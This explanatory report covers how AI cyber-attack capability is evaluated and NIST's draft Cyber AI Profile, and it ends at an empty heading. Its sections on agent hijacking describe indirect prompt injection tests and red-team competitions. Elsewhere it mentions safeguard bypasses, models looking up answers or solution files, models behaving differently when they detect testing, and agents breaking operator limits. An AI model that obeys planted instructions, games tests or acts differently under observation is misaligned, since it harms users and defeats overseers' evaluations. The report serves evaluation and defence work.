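# Measuring the adversarial capability of AI systems in cyber attack and defence

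## What adversarial cyber capability means and how it is tested

The adversarial cyber capability of an AI system is how well it can carry out the tasks of a cyber attack, either alone or by helping a person. The system includes more than a language model, which by itself only produces text. To attack a network, the model also needs a computing budget and a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, keep notes and act over many steps. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, similarly defines a cyber-capable model as one that can perform offensive security tasks once someone has built it into an agent. This definition deliberately leaves out intent, deployment and harm, which makes it narrow but testable, because an evaluator can set tasks and count how many the system completes.

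AI models' success rates on cyber tasks have risen fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that their average success rate on apprentice-level tasks (work for someone with under a year's experience) rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. A year later, the tasks were much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models compromised a simulated network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier simulated networks.

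### The stages of an attack

Security specialists usually describe an intrusion as a series of stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what the target runs and who works there. The attacker then gains initial access, perhaps through a flaw in a public-facing program, a stolen password or a deceived employee. An ordinary account allows little, so the attacker next seeks higher privileges, such as an administrator's. The attacker then moves through the network from the first machine towards the ones that hold something valuable. The final stage is carrying out the objective, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom or disrupting machinery. Real attacks skip stages, repeat them or return to earlier ones.

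A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and an AI system can be good at one and poor at the other.

Most tests cover only part of this sequence. A capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver has to find a hidden string, typically tests one or two skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that its puzzles cover only some of what a real attack needs. In AISI's first two cyber ranges (simulated networks for attacks of many steps), the model started with access to a small network that nobody was defending. Success there is no evidence that a model could get in from outside, or stay hidden from a security team looking for it.

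Nearly all of these skills are useful to defenders too. Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often have to show that it is exploitable before anyone will pay for the repair. This is why organisations hire "red teams" to attack them. AISI has tried this with AI by having several frontier models attack a copy of its own systems. Every model found something worth patching, and the work involved the same sort of multi-step attack that AISI's cyber ranges test.

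In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attackers were also using AI frameworks originally designed for red teams (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The same skill does not necessarily help both sides equally. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An incident in July 2026 offers a small piece of evidence for his view. According to Siddik, when staff at the AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse real attack commands with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

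### Who does the testing

The main public body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance includes the draft Cyber AI Profile for organisations that use AI or face attackers who do. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The models the centre has tested include DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which NIST lists as an April 2026 evaluation. The centre also drafts advice for other testers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, covers tests that a computer can run and mark, and says that they cannot meet every purpose. A later draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, which is how much better people perform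 a task with AI than without it.

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence (SI)" where they had written AI. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. A recent US document about SI therefore concerns the same systems as an older one about AI.

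AISI, founded in 2023, does more of the published cyber testing than any other government body cited here, and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, focuses on the threat. It advises organisations and assesses what attackers are doing, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* includes projections to 2028. It also advised AISI on building its harder ranges.

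Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own systems. They have the fullest access to these systems but also the most obvious stake in the results. Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and Irregular, a company with its own private collection of cyber tests. Ten governments and blocs, including the US, the UK and the EU, pool their methods through a network of public testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's guide, *Best Practice* (July 2026), mostly covers automated tests of single models, but much of its advice also applies to agents.

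### Capability, propensity, safeguarded performance and risk

Reports of test results often run four different things together.

Capability is what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get the best out of it. Evaluators call that effort elicitation, and it includes rewording instructions, improving the scaffold and raising the budget. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as one from a weak model.

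Propensity is what a system tends to do when it can choose for itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats evaluating propensity as separate from evaluating capability. The distinction is useful because a capability test instructs the model to attack, so a high score doesn't show whether the model would attack unasked. A highly skilled model could never misuse its skill, and one with little skill could still repeatedly try to access systems without authorisation.

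Safeguarded performance is what users can get from the released product with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results therefore do not describe the public versions. Testing without safeguards is still useful because safeguards can be bypassed. AISI found a way past them in every system it had tested by late 2025, although for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months apart from it. Developers of open-weight models cannot make users keep the safeguards. A low score with safeguards on is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have refused it, and evaluators measuring capability have to separate the two.

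Risk also depends on factors outside the test: who has the system, whom they want to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. Siddik insists that benchmark scores give "cyber-capable" a practical meaning but do not estimate real-world risk. Events in autumn 2026 support this distinction. In September, after a summer of large capability gains and record numbers of software patches, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise, but said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. Martin relays the agency's account that AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A test of the hardest task a model can do would have missed most of this change. The change fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026),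 which expects hostile actors to keep their goals and pursue them with more speed and scale.

### The parts of a test

A score belongs to a whole set-up, of which the model is one part. The others are:

- **the scaffold**, which can matter a great deal. On a public test of software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over a minimal one, though the gap has since narrowed;
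- **the tools**, meaning the programs the model may run and whether it can reach the internet;
- **the token budget**, the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, which serves as a rough measure of effort;
- **the number of attempts** at each task;
- **the scoring rule**, which might count the share of attempts that succeed, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the number of steps completed;
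- **the safeguards**, on or off.

An invented example shows how much the budget and the number of attempts can do. Suppose a test has ten puzzles. A certain model always solves four of them quickly. On another four it is hit and miss, with a one-in-four chance on each attempt however many tokens it has. It always solves the last two as well, but only after about 5 million tokens of work. If a puzzle counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected scores are:

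| Token budget per attempt | Attempts per puzzle | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 10 million | 1 | 70% |
| 1 million | 5 | 71% |
| 10 million | 5 | 91% |

The model is the same in every row. Five attempts raise its chance of solving each hit-and-miss puzzle from 0.25 to $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$, while the bigger budget makes the two long puzzles solvable. The middle rows are not interchangeable, because no number of one-million-token attempts will ever solve the long puzzles. The scoring rule also matters. If the evaluator reported the average success per attempt, five attempts at the small budget would still give 50%. The right rule depends on the question. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs to succeed only once, but one facing an alert defender may get a single try.

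Real measurements show the same effect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes work with Irregular in which AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run at the 50-million limit cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to change a decision about its release. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that evaluators should report a curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound.

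A bigger budget does not always improve an agent's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget made a negligible difference to one model on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The model may simply have been using tokens without making progress. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench with a defensive benchmark in which an agent investigates security data. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but on the defensive test the top scorer was relatively cheap and more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. A plausible explanation, which AISI offers for its own results, is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its work. An agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it can follow a wrong lead in an investigation for a long time without finding out. Evaluators still need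 to report the budget. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Even a carefully measured score goes out of date quickly. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Scores can also change between versions of a model with the same name. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which completed both of AISI's ranges, including one that no model had completed before. A better scaffold can similarly raise the score of a model that has not changed.

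Averages also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. Assessing a particular skill therefore requires looking at the results for that skill.

Comparing models over time conflicts with finding out how capable they are. To track progress over the years, an evaluator needs to keep the budget and scaffold the same. AISI therefore limits models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold when it estimates their time horizons (the length of task, in human expert time, that a system completes at a stated success rate). AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to mark every model's answers by the same rules, but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is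 to find out what a model can do at its best. An evaluator who wants both to track progress and to measure models at their best therefore has to run at least two sets of tests.

Repeating a test does not remove every error. Evaluators who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report will overstate the model's capability. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to keep a separate set of tasks for the final score. Models sometimes cheat by looking up answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. A hosting company may serve a degraded version of a model without saying so. Some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Reading the transcripts catches some of these problems, but the Network cautions that a model that never mentions being tested may still have detected the test.

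## Official guidance on securing AI systems

An AI system can be the target of a cyber attack as well as the attacker. A company that connects a chatbot to its customer records, for instance, gives intruders a new way to reach those records. NIST's main guidance for organisations in this position is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote at NIST and at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Following the Profile is voluntary. NIST released it in December 2025 as a "preliminary draft", a stage before the first full public draft, and warned that it might change significantly.

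### The structure of the Cyber AI Profile

The Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which lists the outcomes a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions. Govern covers strategy, responsibilities and dealings with suppliers. Identify covers knowing what the organisation owns and what could go wrong with it, and Protect covers safeguards. Once an attack has begun, Detect covers noticing it, Respond covers containing it and Recover covers getting back to normal.

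The functions divide into categories and then into 106 subcategories, each of which specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. For example, the outcome for ID.AM-02 (Identify, Asset Management) is that the organisation keeps an inventory of its software, services and systems.

Megas and colleagues go through all 106 subcategories and add whatever AI changes. Each row of the draft's tables has a column of general remarks and a column for each of three "focus areas". Secure covers protecting the AI systems that an organisation uses, Defend covers using AI in its own defence, and Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI. Each subcategory gets a proposed priority under each focus area. Priority 1 outcomes are among the most critical for that focus area and should usually come first, followed by priority 2. Priority 3 is labelled "foundational", which Megas and colleagues distinguish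 from low priority. Where AI makes no difference, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

Megas and colleagues describe setting the priorities as subjective, based on expertise and on what they have seen in the field, and expect organisations to adjust them. They also decline to define AI, so the Profile covers everything from decades-old expert systems to agents built on language models. This keeps the document from becoming outdated quickly, but it also makes much of the advice very general.

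### One subcategory in three columns

Under subcategory ID.RA-01, an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. Most security teams already do some of this by scanning their software for known flaws. The general remarks add that AI brings new classes of vulnerability, such as adversarial input (input designed to make a model misbehave), and that AI systems can also exploit ordinary software flaws. All three focus areas give the subcategory priority 1, for different reasons.

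Suppose a bank has a customer-service chatbot. Under Secure, the bank has to add the new classes of vulnerability to its records, including the risk that the chatbot might obey an instruction hidden in a customer's message, which an ordinary software scanner would not report. Under Defend, the bank looks for the same sort of weakness in the AI tool that sorts its security alerts, and uses recent threat reports to keep its defences current. Thwart concerns the rest of the bank's software, which may contain no AI. Attackers with AI may exploit flaws there sooner, so the bank has to find and fix such flaws faster than its old policy required.

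In other rows the priorities differ between columns:

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-01: identifying vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-07: managing changes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-08: handling reports of vulnerabilities | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ID.AM-07: keeping inventories of data | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ID.IM-02: learning from security tests | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PR.AA-05: managing access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 |

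Some of these differences make obvious sense. Handling vulnerability reports, for example, is more urgent under Thwart because AI speeds up exploitation. It is harder to see why managing changes gets its lowest priority under Secure, the only one of the three columns with AI-specific advice on it. The other two say that standard practices apply, yet give it priority 1. A reader can't easily tell whether the number reflects how much the outcome matters or how much AI changes it.

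### What Secure covers

Secure covers AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. Megas and colleagues name models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data as components. Their examples of systems in scope include one that a power company uses to balance loads on its grid and one that a restaurant uses to take orders.

Official guidance gives several reasons why flaws in AI systems are harder to deal with than ordinary software flaws. An AI system's behaviour depends more on context, changes more and is harder to inspect, so its flaws are harder to find, confirm, diagnose and document. They can also be harder to fix. A flaw in ordinary software is usually in particular lines of code, which a programmer can rewrite, but a model's behaviour comes from its training. Some of its flaws are inherent in the model or its training data, so there may be no line to rewrite.

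The draft illustrates the difference with two services that fetch information. Designers can tightly control what a service returns when it sends fixed queries to a conventional database, but they can't control it as exactly when the service uses AI to find whatever matches the meaning of a request. The draft's general rule is to treat a model as being as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while running, so a chatbot with access to payroll data needs the same protection as that data.

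Much of the advice on agents follows from this, because an organisation that can't repair a model can still limit what it can do. Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI systems their own identities and credentials, so that every action is traceable, and granting agents only the permissions their role requires. Both recommendations are priority 1 under Secure. Some agents can run arbitrary code. For most applications, the draft advises organisations to restrict, isolate or remove this ability, or to make it subject to approval and monitoring. A named person should also be responsible for what each AI system does. These measures are familiar from managing staff accounts, and whatever protection they provide remains when the model itself fails.

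### Inventories, provenance, change control and testing

An organisation can protect only the AI it knows about. Suppliers increasingly build AI into products that customers already have, and Megas and colleagues warn that these features aren't always easy to spot. The most concrete list of what to record is under Defend: models, agents, data, access keys, the interfaces that connect programs, and the permissions of each. The list is meant for defensive tools, but nothing in it is specific to them. Secure puts more weight on how information moves. It gives priority 1 to mapping network traffic and suggests sorting it by whether it comes from staff, conventional automated processes, the organisation's own AI systems or outside. Monitoring traffic to and from the places where models and datasets are stored can help reveal attempts to tamper with them.

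Provenance is a record of where something came from and what has happened to it since. According to the draft, the provenance of an AI system's data should carry as much weight as the origin of its software and hardware. This includes both the data used to train the model and the data it receives in use. The record should even cover changes that a training program makes to data in memory and never saves, because an unexplained change may be a sign of poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data in order to corrupt the model.

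Buyers should apply the same standards to their suppliers. Before signing a contract, they should consider how open a supplier is about its data, training and evaluation. The draft also recommends an "AI software bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. A small firm buying access to a commercial model would find this guidance hard to follow, since developers usually keep their training data secret.

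The guidance advises organisations to log every change to the hardware, software, settings and training data. Even small changes matter because it can be impossible to predict their effect on a model without making them and testing the result. The Secure column gives priority 1 to tracking a system's configuration settings, and the Defend column extends this to prompts, thresholds and the rules that filter a model's behaviour. Megas and colleagues also want organisations to keep tested backups of validated models and clean datasets. Restoring the old program code after a poisoning attack would not help if the model and its data stayed corrupted.

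The draft gives its least specific advice on testing. It warns that accuracy is often a poor measure of whether a model performs adequately. If 10 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a filter that lets everything through is 99.9% accurate but catches none of them. Organisations should therefore choose measures that reflect the errors they care about, and look for biases in the test data. The general remarks also mention red teaming of AI and joint testing with suppliers, but ID.IM-02, on learning from such tests, has only priority 3 under Secure, with the remark that standard practices apply. This fits badly with the advice on change control, which depends on testing. The rows on evaluations and security tests do not set a pass mark, so organisations still have to decide how secure their systems must be.

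### The revision of the draft

Megas and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026 and received more than 1,400. NIST also held a workshop that month. Participants discussed how to keep the Profile stable over time, the need for consistent terms, and ways to make it easier to use, such as worked use cases (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

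In April NIST proposed changes to the priorities, which commenters had found unclear, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). Some commenters wanted different names or an extra level, and others asked how NIST had arrived at the numbers and why one subcategory could have three different ones. NIST considered clearer definitions and a four-level scale but preferred to drop the priorities altogether. It argued that a hospital and a shop have different needs, that organisations often use several profiles at once and would have to reconcile their rankings, and that any ranking would soon be out of date. Giving an outcome the lowest priority could also do harm, because others might cite the Profile against a security team's request for money to achieve it. NIST had already published profiles without priorities for other technologies, including satellite networks.

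These arguments are reasonable, but without priorities the Profile has 318 entries (106 subcategories across three focus areas) and no suggested order, which organisations with the least expertise need most. NIST says the explanations in each entry will guide them. Another option it listed was to rate how much AI changes each subcategory as minimal, significant or substantial. That would have avoided some of the objections, since how much AI changes a task probably varies less between a hospital and a shop than how urgent the task is, but the ratings would still have become outdated.

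The other proposal concerned the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters thought it ambiguous, partly because regulated industries have their own standard practices, and some said it hid real differences, such as the risks of model theft and attacks through prompts. NIST preferred "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". It maintained that AI often leaves the practice unchanged; for example, encrypting a stored model is no different from encrypting other stored data. NIST had drafted a definition with a reminder for organisations to make sure their safeguards covered AI components, connections and outputs, but it favoured a shorter one stating that the existing security programme is sufficient. The longer version seems safer, because a company may have excellent access controls but never have applied them to its chatbot.

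NIST raised these questions at an online session on 28 April. A second session, on 5 May, covered agents and "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. A third, on 12 May, covered the format. NIST had not published a new draft by mid-November 2026. The project's web page, titled *Cyber SI Profile* under the government's new terminology, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and the December 2025 version as the latest. The priorities therefore remain in the only published text, although NIST would rather remove them.

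### Control overlays and the taxonomy of attacks

NIST is developing a companion series to the Profile, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), with more detail on how to achieve the Profile's outcomes. The series draws on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls (specific safeguards and procedures). Each overlay selects the controls that matter most in a particular situation and adapts them to it. For the outcome on access permissions, for example, the Profile only lists the relevant controls by number, whereas an overlay can explain how to apply them to an agent. Megas and colleagues list overlays for organisations that adapt and use generative AI, for those that use and fine-tune predictive AI (which makes forecasts or classifications), and for those that use agents, either singly or in groups. Because its advice is tied to a type of use, COSAiS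 may restore some of the specificity that the Profile gives up to apply to everyone.

Many of the Profile's entries refer to NIST's taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its main classes for generative AI are evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks, and only the first three apply to predictive AI. Evasion causes a running model to produce wrong outputs. Poisoning corrupts a model or its training data. A privacy attack extracts information that should have stayed hidden. Misuse gets a model to serve a purpose its developer has tried to prevent.

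Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, under the same title and the new number SP 2400-102. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition introduced an index of attacks and mitigations, and the new draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents, which NIST describes as the draft's focus. An index gives each attack a fixed reference, so two organisations can check whether they have tested for the same thing. The Profile still refers to the 2025 edition.

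*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, written in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, deals with agents that cause trouble without any attacker, which neither the Profile nor the taxonomy was written to cover. It offers ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The definition therefore excludes an agent that obeys an intruder's instructions, although the damage could be identical. An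 investigator may have to read the logs to tell which kind of incident has occurred.

### Measuring resistance to attack

None of this guidance says how to tell whether an AI component is secure. The usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of successful attacks}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

A lower rate is better only if the system still does its job, because an agent that refuses every request would have a rate of zero.

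The measure is especially common in tests of agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there as though they came from the user. In a test, the evaluator gives the agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction in the material it reads, and counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

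CAISI's early work on hijacking shows how much the result depends on the choice of attacks. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, worked with its British counterpart to develop new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. The attacks' measured success rate rose from 11% to 81%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. The 11% figure covered only attacks that had not been developed for the new model, and a real attacker has no reason to stick to those.

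Public competitions avoid this problem by letting many people invent attacks. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that CAISI supported with AISI and Gray Swan, an AI security company. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded only if it hijacked the agent without the user noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

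Even the lowest of these rates leaves a substantial risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$ after 100 attempts and about 92% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and an alert defender may stop them early. But planting text in a thousand web pages takes little effort, and a success rate per attempt does not include how many attempts an attacker will get.

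The choice of what to count can change the figure even more. In an earlier competition, Gray Swan divided the number of successful "breaks" by the number of chats. The model at the bottom of its ranking had 4,951 breaks in 76,228 chats, or 6.49%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper on a month-long contest involving 22 models, reports more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks, or roughly 3%. Yet when the organisers built a benchmark from this data, the success rate was close to 100% for every agent they tested. The contest's total includes every clumsy or exploratory attempt, whereas a benchmark can concentrate on attacks that are likely to work. The benchmark figure is therefore more relevant to a company worried about skilled attackers, while the contest's average better reflects the typical contestant.

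A large number of attacks does not guarantee variety either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, possibly because a bigger collection can contain many near-copies of the same attack. A model that has learned to resist only one attack idea could still score well against thousands of near-copies of it.

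A low attack success rate against known attacks is still useful because it shows that a system resists the attacks that are easiest to copy. Repeating the same test after an update can also reveal whether the update has reopened an old weakness. The rate doesn't show how the system would fare against someone who studies it and designs an attack for it. Nor does it show how bad a successful attack would be, because an overall rate counts a trivial lapse the same as a serious theft of data. Weights & Biases notes that results for each type of malicious task give a clearer picture. Any result also becomes outdated as attackers find new methods. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of moving to a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. On that view, an attack success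 rate is better treated as a measurement at one point in time than as lasting proof of security.

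## Official guidance on using AI in defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks

Most organisations have far more ordinary software than AI to protect. NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers that software mainly under its other two focus areas, Defend (using AI to protect a network) and Thwart (withstanding attackers who use AI against it). Agencies in Britain and New Zealand have published shorter advice on the same subjects, and in one case the advice appeared on the same day as a new test result.

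### Uses for AI in defence

Megas and colleagues list sample opportunities for using AI in about 40 of the Profile's 106 subcategories. The most familiar use is sorting alerts. Monitoring tools often raise more than a security team can read, and AI can discard the noise, pick out the most serious threats and pass each one to the right analyst. It can also look for anomalies, such as a login that breaks no fixed rule but is unusual for that employee. During an attack, AI can suggest how to contain the damage. Afterwards, it can work out which systems to restore first and draft progress reports. AI can also help with compliance by summarising a regulation, comparing it with the organisation's policies and flagging defensive actions that would break a rule.

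Some mistakes in these jobs do much more harm than others. A poor summary of a regulation may waste an afternoon, while a tool that wrongly cuts off a hospital's server causes the kind of disruption an attacker might. The Defend priorities don't reflect this difference. Understanding legal requirements has priority 1, while containing incidents, where AI's speed could help most and its errors could hurt most, has priority 3.

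The draft also gives little evidence that the tools work. It states in several rows that AI spots unusual patterns "faster than humans and other automated tools", but it gives no figures there, and speed is of limited use if most alarms are false.

NIST has since developed the documentation part of Defend in a separate draft. In August 2026 it published a preliminary quick-start guide on using generative AI with the Cybersecurity Framework, with comments open until 15 October (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). The guide contains ready-made prompts and three worked cases: reviewing policies, describing an organisation's current security and planning a target for it. The cases come with simulated files from a fictitious company, so readers can try the prompts without giving a model any real documents. This is a cautious place to start, because a person can read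 a draft profile before anyone acts on it. However, if the model records a safeguard as present when it exists only in a policy document, the organisation may not check for it again before an attack.

### Keeping people in control

Most of the conditions on Defend limit what a tool may do by itself. Megas and colleagues recommend human checks and confidence thresholds, which indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on. For example, a tool might block a connection when its confidence is above the threshold and refer the case to an analyst when it is below. The draft adds that changes to the network by AI should need human approval or an automated check against policy. Organisations should also decide which incident notifications an AI system may send without review, since some have legal consequences.

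Another condition is that organisations define in advance when to stop a defensive AI from acting alone (ID.RA-06, on choosing responses to risk). Under other entries, staff then remove the privileges of a compromised agent, examine its logs and go back to a validated version of the model. Deciding this beforehand makes sense because a team under attack may not know whether it can still trust its own tools.

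An attacker has good reason to target the AI tools used to detect attacks. Megas and colleagues give the example of a detector that keeps learning from daily activity, which an attacker could gradually teach to treat harmful behaviour as a false alarm. To prevent this, they propose stopping the detector from learning from live activity, or checking the data first. They also want analysts to learn to recognise invented or manipulated outputs, and organisations to reserve computing capacity so that the defensive AI can still run during an incident.

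All of this takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI. A tool that waits for approval can respond only as fast as the person approving. This helps explain why the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely. Martin reports that he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. Failure also matters less to an attacker, whose agent can fail on nine machines and move on to the tenth, than to a defender, whose agent causes a serious incident if it breaks nine machines.

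The NCSC nevertheless wants defence to become much more automatic. According to Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, the agency envisages AI agents that share insights and fix problems across many organisations, with each organisation controlling its own agents. This would require six core capabilities, some of which still need research. One is AI that is reliable and explainable enough for owners to trust it to make real-time changes at scale. The human checks in the Profile therefore partly substitute for reliability that developers have not yet achieved.

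### Evaluating defensive AI

The Profile's most direct advice on testing AI defence tools is under ID.RA-05, which covers using threats and vulnerabilities to understand risk. Megas and colleagues tell organisations to "Continuously evaluate AI cybersecurity defense capabilities to ensure they are sufficiently mature" for their purpose before deployment. The entry does not name a measure, an interval or a standard. Because the advice is to evaluate "continuously" but also "before deployment", it is unclear whether testing should continue once a tool is live. The only example of technological readiness, given in a footnote, is a Google Cloud blog post introducing AI features for threat intelligence, which is a weak model for an independent evaluation because it is a supplier's announcement.

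Other rows do name measures. Two of them are precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real attacks flagged}}{\text{all events flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real attacks flagged}}{\text{all real attacks}}$$

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed attacks. Lowering a tool's alarm threshold usually improves recall but reduces precision. Some evaluators combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Megas and colleagues warn that the combined score can hide what an organisation needs to know.

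The right standard for a detection tool depends on what the tool can do and who is checking it. Suppose a network suffers 100 attacks. One tool flags 60 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Another flags 75 and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Both have an F1 score of about 67%. A bank with plenty of analysts might prefer the second tool, which misses 25 attacks instead of 40. But if the tool disconnects machines without asking anyone, 50 false alarms could leave 50 members of staff unable to work.

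The draft also suggests recording how often people override the AI. A high rate is a fairly clear sign of trouble, but a low rate may mean either that the tool is right or that the analysts have stopped checking. Megas and colleagues recommend reviewing whether reducing false alarms has led to more missed attacks, which would catch some of these problems. They also suggest "evaluation gates" that stop deployment when quality drops, but don't specify how large a drop should trigger them.

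Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a voluntary document for any organisation, and a universal pass mark for precision would be unreasonable. But an organisation could comply fully with ID.RA-05 by running one test a year, chosen by the supplier. Requiring organisations to write down the measure, the test interval and the acceptable error rate would have let them make their own choices and made those choices possible to check.

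### The attacks that Thwart covers

Megas and colleagues describe three kinds of AI-enabled attack. In the first, attackers deceive staff. They can use AI to write convincing messages, imitate a colleague's voice or face, and build realistic fake websites, and they can tailor the approach to each target with personal details from social media. In the second, attackers use AI to help disguise malware, so that security software looking for the signatures of known malware misses it. In the third, AI agents use ordinary hacking tools to run several phases of an attack, from reconnaissance to collecting data.

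None of these aims is new, but the draft lists three ways in which AI-enabled attacks differ from others. Their speed and scale may prevent defenders from putting countermeasures in place within their usual timelines. They are easier to launch, so less skilled people can attempt more. AI can also adapt, which threatens any defence that relies on recognising something seen before.

The advice is for organisations to scan for flaws more often and replace neglected software and hardware, because attackers may find and use flaws sooner. Organisations should also protect against stolen or guessed passwords with additional layers of security, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). To prepare for fake calls and messages, staff need training that is kept up to date with the latest tricks, and incident responders may need to practise on simulated attacks.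 Security teams already had reasons to do all of these things before generative AI existed.

Under a few more distinctive entries, investigators should look for signs that an attacker used AI, and organisations should have clear criteria for declaring an AI-enabled attack. Megas and colleagues expect many such attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better. The benefit of this work would probably come later, through better knowledge of the threat, because a team containing an intrusion has to disconnect the same machines whether a person or an AI agent broke in.

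### Is standard practice enough?

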